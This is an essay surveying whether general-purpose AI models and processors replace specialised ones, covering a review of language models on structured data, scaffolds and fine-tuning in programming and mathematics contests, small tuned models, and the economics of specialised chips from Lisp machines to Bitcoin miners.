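SimpleFold has a general-purpose architecture, but it only predicts protein structures. A large language model is more general, since anyone can describe a table, a graph or a molecule to it in text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers to assess whether large language models have replaced specialised models across nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and protein structures.

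Rezaee argues that accuracy alone cannot show whether general-purpose models have replaced specialised ones, and distinguishes four abilities. For example, a graph is a set of points with connections between them, and its properties do not depend on the order in which we list the points. A model may be able to *describe* this fact in words. Its input may *preserve* the information needed to use the fact. The model may *compute* the same answer for every order. And it may be able to *learn* to do so from a realistic amount of data. People often take success at one of these as evidence of another.

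Graphs are one of the review's main cases. Fatemi and colleagues kept the graph, the question and the language model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee treats this as a failure to preserve the graph's structure, but if every version of the text lists all the connections, the result is better evidence that the model failed to compute with them. Either way, the weakness lay in the use of text. In a companion study, a small learned encoder that passed the graph directly to the language model improved accuracy by up to 73 points.

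The most direct evidence against language models comes from forecasting. Tan and colleagues took three well-known systems that used a pretrained language model to predict time series, and removed or replaced the language model. Across 13 datasets, the simpler versions did better in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Language models with random weights did at least as well as the pretrained ones. Shuffling the input hardly changed the original systems' predictions, although a forecast should depend on the order of the data. The language model contributed nothing in these three systems, but they were the only ones tested.

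The evidence that general-purpose models can replace specialised ones tends to come with caveats. Language models predict well from tables with only a handful of labelled examples, because pretraining gives them some information about what the columns mean, but conventional methods overtake them as the number of examples grows. The strongest case is MoLFormer, a transformer that was trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text strings and then beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks. But MoLFormer is a chemistry model, so its results show that a general architecture can replace a specialised one and are little evidence that a general-purpose model can.

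Rezaee concludes that specialisation has mostly moved elsewhere. For example, SaProt, a protein language model, uses a separate program to encode a protein's shape in letters from a short alphabet, which its designers added to the model's vocabulary. Researchers made similar fixes for tables, by adding a graph-based attention layer, and for chemistry, by adding outside tools. Rezaee found no shared authors or institutions among these groups, which makes it less likely that they simply copied each other.

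SimpleFold partly fits the pattern, because its evolutionary information moved from alignments into another model's weights. But "relocated" covers both structure that people put back by hand, as in SaProt, and structure that training produces, and only the first counts against Sutton's lesson. The claim that structure relocates is also hard to refute unless someone specifies how much specialised structure a system would have to lose to disprove it, because almost any successful system has some somewhere.

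The review has other weaknesses, most of which Rezaee acknowledges. One person did all the screening. A check against an independent rater suggests that the screening rule wrongly discarded about 6% of the eligible papers it considered. The review covers little outside tables, graphs, time series and images, with two works on protein structure and one on code. Of the 43 studies that matter most to the conclusions, 86% do not report enough to judge whether the competing models had similar computing budgets, and 88% do not address whether the test data had leaked into training.

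The graph experiment also dates from 2022–2023, and today's language models are far more capable, so the figure of 61.8 points may no longer apply to them. The review is about models that work through language, so it leaves out the comparison between AlphaFold and SimpleFold, neither of which works that way.

### Narrow models that learn what they know

A model can also be specialised without much hand-coded knowledge. TabPFN, which Rezaee uses as a baseline for language models, predicts missing values in tables. Its designers trained it on a great many artificial prediction problems. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the labels of the rest without changing its weights, which is another example of amortisation. According to Rezaee, TabPFN outperformed the standard method, boosted decision trees, on small datasets and matched carefully tuned automatic systems while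 running 230 times as fast.

TabPFN contains no language model, and little in its architecture is specific to tables. Its inductive bias comes mainly from the artificial problems it was trained on, and this bias turned out to be useful for more than the tables it was designed for. With some light preparation of the data, the same approach works for time series, and with added information about each point's neighbours it competes with networks built for graphs. People still chose how to generate the problems, so human judgement enters through the training data, as Brooks would point out. In tests on 142 datasets, such models were strongest on small and medium-sized tables whose new rows resembled the old ones. Decision trees and other methods did as well or better elsewhere, for example when the data changed over time.

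Weather forecasting has changed in the same way. Traditional forecasts use supercomputers to solve physical equations, while newer AI models learn how weather develops from past data. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) found that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It was about as accurate as those forecasts in predicting the storms' strength.

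That covers part of one season, and the center uses the model alongside others, so for now it supplements the older methods. But a narrow model produced by a general learning method now competes with physics programs and human experts.

### A test of what specialisation is worth

Rezaee proposes an experiment to measure how much a language model loses by lacking built-in structure. It would use artificial tasks whose rules the researchers know exactly, such as combining a set of numbers whose order does not matter, or working out a property of a point in a graph from its neighbours. Researchers would make the tasks harder in steps and measure the gap

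Δ(c) = L_general(c) − L_specialised(c)

where c is the complexity of the structure and L is each model's error. One competitor is a network with the right structure built in. The others give a language model the same problem as text, either with no hint, with a statement of the rule, with worked examples, or in a standard format that loses no information. Fresh rules for every run and meaningless names for the variables would stop a model from relying on memory.

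The main measurement would not be accuracy but how badly each model breaks the rule:

violation = max |f(x) − f(π(x))|, over all reorderings π

Here f(x) is the model's answer for the input x, and π(x) is the same input in a different order. If a model outputs 40 as the sum of a list of numbers and 43 as the sum of the same list reversed, the violation is at least 3. A network that ignores order by design always has a violation of zero. The experiment would also record how much computation each prediction takes, since equally accurate models can need very different amounts.

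If built-in structure matters more as problems become more complex, the gap Δ(c) should rise. A flat or erratic gap would count against Rezaee's hypothesis. Because the comparison holds model size fixed, it could not show whether a larger language model would close the gap. Rezaee notes that this would need a second series of runs at different scales. The comparison also leaves out general networks that learn directly from raw data. Adding a standard transformer trained on the tasks themselves would bring the experiment much closer to the choice protein researchers face.

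## As language models improve, do hand-built workflows and domain-tuned models survive?

When developers adapt a language model to a particular job, a newer general model may soon do that job as well without the adaptation. Developers can build a scaffold of hand-written prompts, steps, tools and control code around the model, or they can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples from one domain. Scaffolds that make up for a weakness in the model have tended to lose their value when a stronger model came out, sometimes within a year. Fine-tuned models are more likely to last if they are much cheaper to run or have learned from data that general models never see.

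### What scaffolds and fine-tuning do

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple scaffold for a test in which models repair faults in real software. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the scaffold carries it out, shows the model the output and prompts it for the next action. Without this loop, the model could not check whether its repair worked. After each turn, the scaffold also shows the model how much text it may still produce. The prompt instructs the model not to change the project's own tests, because the graders use them and could otherwise reject a sound repair.

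Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In 2024, for example, OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model, called o1-ioi, for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It resumed o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems, which improved the model's C++ code, and trained it to present answers in the contest's format.

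### A hand-built strategy and the model that followed it

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison between a scaffold and a better model. Contestants at the 2024 olympiad had ten hours for six problems, each divided into subtasks, and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Only the best score on each subtask counted. OpenAI entered o1-ioi with a scaffold that worked as follows:

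1. It gave the model each subtask separately and collected 10,000 programs for it.
2. It had the model write code that produced 256 random test inputs, and more code to check that these inputs were valid.
3. It grouped together programs that gave the same output on every test input.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors, for failing the public examples and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI had tuned the penalties by simulating previous olympiads.
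5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI later tried the same problems with o3, a newer model, and dropped nearly all of this. It gave o3 each problem whole, collected 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
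|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation spent | 395.64 |

The fine-tuned model could already write enough good programs for a gold medal, but the hand-built selection strategy could not reliably find them. Choosing programs at random scored 156 points, and submitting all of them scored 362. The hand-built strategy scored 213, only 57 points more than random choice.

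Part of o3's advantage came from learning to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small cases and compared the results. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without OpenAI programming the step. These checks partly replaced o1-ioi's hand-built tests, much as AlphaGo Zero learned to play without AlphaGo's hand-made features.

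The paper also breaks down the contributions in more detail, using ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Fine-tuning raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the clustering and ranking that followed raised it to 2214. The simple filter therefore added more than twice as many points as the later steps combined. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

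These results do not show how much difference removing the scaffold made, because o3 was also a newer model with more reinforcement learning. The version tested on the olympiad had also been trained on more recent data, although OpenAI checked that the data did not include the contest problems. OpenAI did not report how o3 scored with o1-ioi's strategy, which might have raised its score further. It also did not say how much of o3's training consisted of programming problems, so o3 may have gained through training some of the specialisation that people built into o1-ioi. But o3's score on SWE-bench Verified was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond contests.

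Researchers soon returned to hand-built strategies for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, an NVIDIA scaffold that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in turn. It closely resembles o1-ioi's strategy. With GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b became the first open model, meaning one that anyone can download, to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad.

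A year later, developers were still combining both kinds of specialisation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that fine-tunes models on selected and synthetic programming problems, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests. During competitions, a hand-designed loop called GenCorrect has the models refine their answers repeatedly. A team that cannot train a model as large as the leading laboratories' can thus use such a loop to get better answers from a smaller one.

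### Mathematics after AlphaProof

In 2024, the best AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from two specialised systems. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language. The systems then took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two 4.5-hour sessions.

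AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) explains that a language model's reasoning is difficult to verify when it works in ordinary language. Lean removed this difficulty, which gave reinforcement learning a dependable reward. But few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a fine-tuned version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into it, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal problems. It could also specialise in a single very hard problem by running a fresh round of reinforcement learning on that problem and variations of it.

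The following year, Google DeepMind (2025) reached gold-medal standard with an advanced version of Gemini. Its developers still used some domain knowledge. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they say they trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, gave it a selected collection of good solutions and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. But it used no tools, so Lean had no part in producing the answers. OpenAI's model achieved gold in the same year, also without tools or internet access.

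OpenAI makes a stronger claim of generality for its 2026 work on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the answer, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had not aimed it specifically at this problem.

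*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives less detail about how general its system was. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions on n on-off switches, each involving three of them, and asks whether any setting satisfies the whole list. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for the problem needs time that grows exponentially with n, even if more slowly than 2^n. Anthropic's paper refutes it with an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent o(n) becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, and that also counts the settings that work. In the paper's provenance statement, Anthropic credits an "internal Claude research model" with finding the core of the algorithm, using 14 million tokens (pieces of text) of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude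 to improve the presentation. Anthropic does not say in the statement whether the internal model had extra training in mathematics.

Lean's role in this work differed from its role in AlphaProof, where it supplied the training signal. AI models wrote a formal version of Anthropic's proof, and Lean checked it. This guarantees the theorem as stated in the Lean file, but someone still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic left the comparison to AI models. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis at the same time, and its Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does:

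- in the paper, 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)
- in Lean, 2^O(n · (log log n)² / √log n)

In both expressions the factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the slower time still refutes the hypothesis.

Specialised provers survive. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that work in Lean. One, Harmonic's Aristotle, combines a fine-tuned model with Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning, and it also reached gold-medal standard in 2025. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. These systems produce proofs that a computer can check, which is useful even if a general model can find the argument. A mathematician who wants a long proof in Lean may still choose a specialised prover, though Anthropic's 3-SAT work shows that general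 models can also write such proofs.

A general model can also work in one field with a scaffold built for another. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function while using Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, using a division of labour that nobody had designed for number theory. The copies ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs.

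### Do agents still need people to organise them?

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that people would remain responsible for organising AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions towards a goal. Mollick, who teaches management, had thought that getting agents to work well as a group would take careful design, like building a company.

His main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours in September 2026. OpenAI divided thousands of agents into groups with different problems and moved the effort to Navier–Stokes as they made progress. Its Codex system passed the best ideas between groups. Within each group the agents organised themselves, exchanging about 2.7 million messages in all. People and software still set the goals, formed the groups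 and changed the direction of the work, so some scaffolding remained, but very little for a project of this size.

Mollick sees the same change in everyday work. Companies built elaborate systems to give models the right information at the right time, but models then learned to search for it themselves. Users wrote chains of prompts that took a model through a task step by step, but newer models plan the steps better. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences.

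His examples show that agents can organise large projects with little help. They are weaker evidence that human design would add nothing, because nobody ran the Navier–Stokes project with a more carefully designed organisation for comparison.

Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, goes further and argues that elaborate workflows now make the best models worse. By a "factory" he means a fixed pipeline that takes agents through the stages of writing software. In his experience, OpenAI's o1 made it unnecessary to ask a model to reason step by step, and GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks without a separate planning stage. Another workflow existed only because Anthropic's Fable 5, which made good decisions, was expensive. Developers had a cheaper model do the work and consult Fable when it needed a decision. Zmiev says Opus 5.5 removed the need for this by making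 similar decisions at a fraction of the cost. Many workflows, he adds, stayed popular for months after they had stopped helping, which fits Sutton's complaint that people become attached to what they build into their systems.

Zmiev also cites an experiment in which agents wrote software for Zstd, a data-compression format, under 26 different instructions about how to test their work. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and those given popular ready-made instruction files did worse. Asking agents to write tests before the code also lowered the results, as it did in a separate measurement Zmiev cites.

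The Zstd experiment is better evidence against generic advice than against scaffolds in general. The agents mostly applied the suggested techniques superficially. When told to use a formal proof tool, for example, they tended to prove simple facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. The highest score went to agents given a short list of hints aimed at their usual mistakes, but the lead was narrow and may have been luck. None of the instructions gave an agent a tool or source of information specific to Zstd, so the experiment could not show how much that would help.

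The team that created SWE-agent, an influential program for getting models to repair software, later asked whether something a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. According to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, its central part is about 100 lines of code and it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Connecting it to a model and a computer takes somewhat more code. This suggests that a model that can already plan and use a command line needs little more than a way to run commands and see the results.

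Zmiev says that mini-swe-agent also matched or outperformed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on DeepSWE, another test of software work. This can't be checked against the current leaderboard because, as Epoch AI notes, all its entries run in mini-swe-agent, so it compares models rather than scaffolds. A direct test would run the same model in each scaffold with the same budget.

Even Zmiev keeps some structure. He still finds it useful for an agent to ask the user what the software should do, because no model can infer an unstated preference from the code alone. He also accepts that many of the older workflows still help small models that run on a user's own computer, which agrees with the results for gpt-oss-120b.

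### The case for small tuned models

Fine-tuned models can be worth having even when a general model is just as capable, because many of them are small. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an article republished by O'Reilly, begins with chess, where chatbots often make illegal moves and Stockfish plays far better on an ordinary computer. Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter language model on a Mac mini, and it correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. This small experiment provides little evidence about specialisation, because it included no general model for comparison and tested how well the model predicted human moves, not how well it played.

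The article's other examples are more useful. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some information-search tests. Another 4-billion-parameter model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 models in a few kinds of negotiation, such as bargaining over a salary. The Docling models, which start at 258 million parameters, extract text from PDF files, which avoids the cost of running a large model on a hundred pages. Terminus-4B supplements a larger general model by running commands for it, which saves computation without making the combined system less capable.

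Fine-tuning has also become cheap. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W + B · A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. A company that hosts models can keep one copy of W and load a different B and A for each customer. Owning the model also lets a developer restrict its output, for example to legal chess moves, which is difficult with a chatbot that someone else runs.

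The law firm CMS describes a hedge fund that trained a model on the working practices of its own investment staff. The model made almost 30% fewer errors than leading general models, reportedly at a fourteenth of the cost. CMS argues that this lead may last longer than earlier leads because it came from private information and professional judgement. A better general model would still lack that information, although the fund could supply some of it in the prompt. CMS says this works on a small scale but is more of an add-on than a change to the model.

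### How long the leads have lasted

The best-documented leads held by specialised systems were short. OpenAI published a better score for o3 within half a year of o1-ioi competing at the olympiad. In July 2025, Gemini surpassed the result that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had achieved a year earlier. Both leads were on problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest problems for a laboratory to use in reinforcement learning. A lead could last longer in a domain where answers can't be checked this way.

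There is less evidence on small domain-tuned models. Rosenblat's August 2026 article compares them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which already had more capable successors. It gives no results against those successors, so some of the small models' leads in accuracy may have disappeared by the time it was published. Small general models are improving too. Rosenblat notes that Qwen, a 27-billion-parameter model that can run on one consumer graphics card, sometimes outranks the top models of a few months earlier. Models tuned from an older base could lose their advantage as a result, but developers also get a better base to tune.

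A lead in cost is easier to assess, because the owner only needs the model to pay for itself before something better replaces it. If tuning costs F, and each use costs g with a general model and t with the tuned one, the owner breaks even after

F / (g − t)

uses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that tuning costs $50,000, the general model costs 1.4 cents per use and the tuned one a fourteenth of that, 0.1 cents. The owner breaks even after about 3.8 million uses. If the general model's price halves at the outset, the figure rises to about 8.3 million. A bank that reads millions of similar documents a month could recover the money quickly, while a company with a few thousand might never do so.

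Even heavy users may benefit from waiting before tuning a model. According to Rosenblat, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla points out that a general model makes particular sense early in a company's life, when people are still working out what the problem is.

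## Why does computing swing between general and specialised hardware?

Designing a chip for one kind of calculation is risky, much like fine-tuning a model for one job, because either investment loses money if general products catch up too soon. General processors usually did catch up from the 1980s to the early 2000s, but their progress has since slowed.

### What a single-purpose circuit saves

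The designers of a CPU don't know which programs it will run, so they give much of the chip to cache, a small, fast memory for data that the program may need next. Without the right data nearby, the processor sits idle, and it could do millions of calculations in the time it takes to fetch something from a hard drive. Designers who know the calculation in advance also know which data it needs and when, so they can use more of the chip for arithmetic. Their circuits also waste less power, which makes higher speeds possible because heat usually limits how fast a processor can run.

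*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, illustrates the trade-off by comparing an NVIDIA P100 GPU with an Intel Xeon CPU. The GPU could move 732 gigabytes of data a second to and from memory, while the CPU could move 77. But the GPU took 80 clock cycles to reach its nearest cache, and the CPU took 5 to 12. The GPU is therefore better when programmers can predict which data it will need, and worse when they can't.

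A calculation suits a specialised chip if it has some of these four properties:

- It is parallel, so many parts of it can run at the same time.
- It is regular, with the same steps arriving at predictable intervals.
- It is local, needing little data from memory for each piece of arithmetic.
- It tolerates low precision, so the chip can work with fewer digits.

Database transactions are poorly suited to specialised chips because they arrive unpredictably and are risky to run in parallel. If an account holds $125 and a chip approves two $100 withdrawals at the same moment, the bank pays out $75 more than the account holds. Plenty of businesses would buy a chip that processed transactions faster, but an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for this work was in wide use.

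### When a specialised chip pays for itself

A specialised chip usually costs more than a general one because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of general chips, replacing each with a better one every few years. Thompson and Spanuth compare the total computation that the two options provide. If the series of general chips would last T years, the specialised chip is the better choice when

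P_s · T ≥ ∫ P_u · e^(rt) dt, from t = 0 to T

P_s is the specialised chip's performance, which stays fixed. P_u is the performance of today's general chip, and r is the continuous rate at which later ones improve. Working out the integral and dividing both sides by P_u · T gives

P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), where r = ln(1 + λ)

and λ is the improvement per year. The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the T years, as a multiple of where they started.

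For a chip with a twofold advantage, the two sides are equal when rT is about 1.26. If general chips improve by 48% a year, r is 0.392 and T is about 3.2 years. At 8% a year, r is 0.077 and T is about 16 years. These periods are longer than the two and nine years that general chips need to match the specialised chip, because general chips must then also make up the lead in total computation that the specialised chip has built up.

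T depends on how many chips share the cost of the design:

T = (m/2) · (1 + F/(κN))

Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps each general chip, F is the fixed cost of the specialised design, κ is the cost of making one chip, and N is the number made. Thompson and Spanuth set m at four years, F at $30 million (for an older manufacturing technology) and κ at $50. They also assume that a general chip costs $100 in total, because its share of fixed costs adds another $50. If a company makes a million specialised chips, each costs $80, including $30 for its share of the design cost. That is four-fifths of the price of a general chip, so a specialised chip has to last only four-fifths as long, or 3.2 years.

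The table shows how many chips a specialised design needs to break even.

| Speed advantage | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

These thresholds are rough, and some of them rest on an unrealistic comparison. If the design cost is spread over only 15,000 specialised chips, each costs $2,050, as much as 20.5 general chips. Buying one general chip every four years would take 82 years, which is longer than any buyer plans ahead. A real buyer would get about 20 general chips at once and divide the work among them, which is easiest for the parallel calculations that suit specialised chips anyway. On that comparison, with the same costs, a hundredfold advantage pays off after about 3,000 specialised chips and a twofold one after 200,000, however fast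 general chips are improving.

The rate of improvement in general chips still matters, because a specialised design takes time to finish and has to stay competitive while it is on sale. Google took 15 months to develop its first AI chip. If general chips improve by 48% a year, a planned twofold advantage shrinks to about 1.2 over that time, but at 8% a year it is still about 1.8. Slower progress in general chips therefore favours specialised ones, as in the model, even if the model's exact numbers are unreliable.

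Rewriting software can add a great deal to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting code for a new chip costs about $11 a line. For a program of 100,000 lines, this is roughly $1 million, which raises the thresholds by only about 3%. Rewriting a program the size of Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million. At 8% a year, a twofold advantage would then need about 1.4 million chips instead of 81,000.

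The same forces affected household motors. In the 1910s Hamilton Beach sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors improved more slowly than computer chips, and manufacturers now fit a different motor to each appliance. If motors had improved as quickly as chips, one design might have been powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a small fan.

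### Did general chips really slow down?

Until about 2005, making transistors smaller let them switch faster without making each square millimetre of the chip hotter. When this stopped working, manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds much, so they began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. CPU performance on one standard test grew by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year after that.

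The model's figures of 48% and 8% show a much sharper slowdown. They come from a quality-adjusted US government price index and measure how fast prices fell. Thompson and Spanuth treat them as rates at which performance per dollar rose, but when prices fall 48%, the same money buys about 92% more. At that rate, a twofold advantage would not have paid off in their model at any volume. The correction barely changes the 8% figure.

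The more serious dispute is whether prices really fell so slowly in later years. The official index followed the price of each chip over time. This worked while Intel was cutting the prices of its older chips, but by the 2010s Intel had mostly stopped doing that and was selling better chips at the same prices. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of a processor that cost $182 in 2015 and a faster replacement that cost the same in 2017. An index that only follows each chip's own price shows no change, although buyers got more for their money.

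Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that prices adjusted for performance on a standard test fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by 6%. If 42% replaces 8% in the model, a twofold advantage needs about 760,000 chips, nearly as many as in the years of rapid progress. But the 42% figure depends heavily on how they measured quality. When they adjusted for technical characteristics such as clock speed instead, the price declines slowed sharply after 2004, much as in the official index.

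A simpler comparison suggests the slowdown was real. According to Adams and Sawyer, the average test score of Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11.5% a year. At that rate, the threshold for a twofold advantage is about 126,000 chips, which is closer to Thompson and Spanuth's figure for the slow years than to their figure for the fast years.

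### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

AI researchers saw early on how quickly general processors could catch up with specialised ones. Many of them wrote programs in Lisp, a language in which the programmer doesn't have to specify in advance whether a value is a number, a word or a list. The computer has to check the value's type while the program runs, and on an ordinary processor each check took extra instructions. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built computers that stored a type tag with every value and had special circuits to check the tag while the main calculation continued. Symbolics and other companies sold commercial versions in the 1980s, typically for tens of thousands of dollars.

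Manufacturers sold only thousands of Lisp machines, which gave them little money to fund new processor designs, while a huge market funded improvements to ordinary microprocessors. General-purpose processors improved by about 52% a year, enough to erase a twofold performance advantage in around 20 months. By the late 1980s, workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp about as well and cost much less, partly because compilers had become better at translating Lisp into ordinary machine instructions. The market for Lisp machines collapsed, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

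Japan's government made a larger investment in specialised hardware in 1982, when it began the ten-year Fifth Generation project. The project aimed to develop parallel computers for logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Its researchers built working prototypes with hundreds of processors, but ordinary computers had improved so much by then that few people needed a special machine. The project produced no commercial successor.

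Both cases fit the model, but neither lets us separate the effect of faster general chips from other causes. Demand for AI programs built from hand-written rules also fell in the late 1980s, after many of them had disappointed their users. If general chips had improved more slowly, the specialised machines would have had more time, but that would not have created customers for them. Their designers had built them for a particular approach to AI, so the circuits lost much of their value when researchers moved to other approaches.

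### Graphics chips become programmable

Graphics chips (GPUs) lasted because they had a large market from the start and later became useful for other work. In the 1990s they carried out a fixed series of steps for drawing three-dimensional scenes. Game developers wanted more control over how surfaces and shadows looked, so from 2001 manufacturers let them write short programs for some of the steps. Scientists realised that they could run other calculations by writing them as graphics operations, but this was so awkward that few people tried. In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, which let programmers run general calculations on its GPUs without writing them as graphics operations.

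Neural networks suited these chips well. In 2012, a network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier. Its researchers did not have to pay for the design of a chip, because sales to gamers had already covered it. For users like them, the fixed cost F in the model is close to zero, apart from the cost of new software, and they need no minimum number of chips. Any forecast based on the model therefore has a serious gap, because it leaves out calculations that can benefit from specialised hardware that companies designed for another purpose.

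Estimates of the GPU's advantage over the CPU varied with who measured it. NVIDIA reported that a GPU server ran AlexNet more than 35 times as fast as a CPU server. Researchers at Intel, the largest maker of CPUs, objected that such comparisons often used poorly tuned CPU software. With better software, they still found that GPUs did about 2.5 times as much work, but the smaller lead could change which chip is worth buying.

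Chips needed to be reasonably easy to program as well as have a large market. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a chip called Cell, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. Like GPUs, Cell was very fast at parallel arithmetic, but programmers found it difficult to use, and the companies discontinued the line three years later partly for this reason. GPUs were also difficult to program until CUDA and similar tools made it easier.

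### Bitcoin miners stay specialised

Bitcoin mining went the other way, from general hardware to chips that can do only one thing. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record and earn new coins. To win, a miner has to find a number that gives a result below a target when it is combined with the block's data and put through a fixed scrambling function twice. The only known practical method is to try one number after another. The guesses are independent, follow the same steps and need very little memory, which gives mining three of the four properties that suit a specialised chip. It lacks the fourth, a tolerance for low precision, because the calculation must be exact.

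Miners used ordinary CPUs when Bitcoin began in 2009, and many switched to GPUs the following year. Some then tried chips whose circuits can be rearranged after purchase, and by 2013 companies were selling chips that could only compute Bitcoin's hash function. If such a chip has a thousandfold advantage, CPUs would take about 18 years to match it if they improved by 48% a year, and about 90 years at 8%. These estimates assume that the mining chips stay the same, but they improved quickly too.

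Competition made the change almost impossible to resist. A miner's expected share of the coins is

h / H

where h is the number of guesses that the miner makes each second and H is the number that all miners make. The network adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a new block still appears roughly every ten minutes. When some miners buy faster chips, H rises and everyone else earns less, even though their own machines are as fast as before. Someone using a CPU soon earns less than the electricity costs. In science or business, by contrast, a slower computer usually remains just as useful when somebody else buys a faster one.

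Thompson and Spanuth think that Bitcoin miners would probably have bought specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving rapidly. The calculation miners run is also unusually stable, because changing it would require the agreement of miners who have already bought chips that can't do anything else.

### The wheel of reincarnation

Engineers noticed long ago that specialised hardware tends to become general again. In the early 1960s, computers drew pictures by plotting one point at a time, and the screen went dark whenever the processor stopped to do something else. Designers gave the display its own circuits to read a list of points from memory. They then added commands for moving between lists, reusing shapes such as letters and calculating the points along a line. Each addition made the display hardware more like a complete computer.

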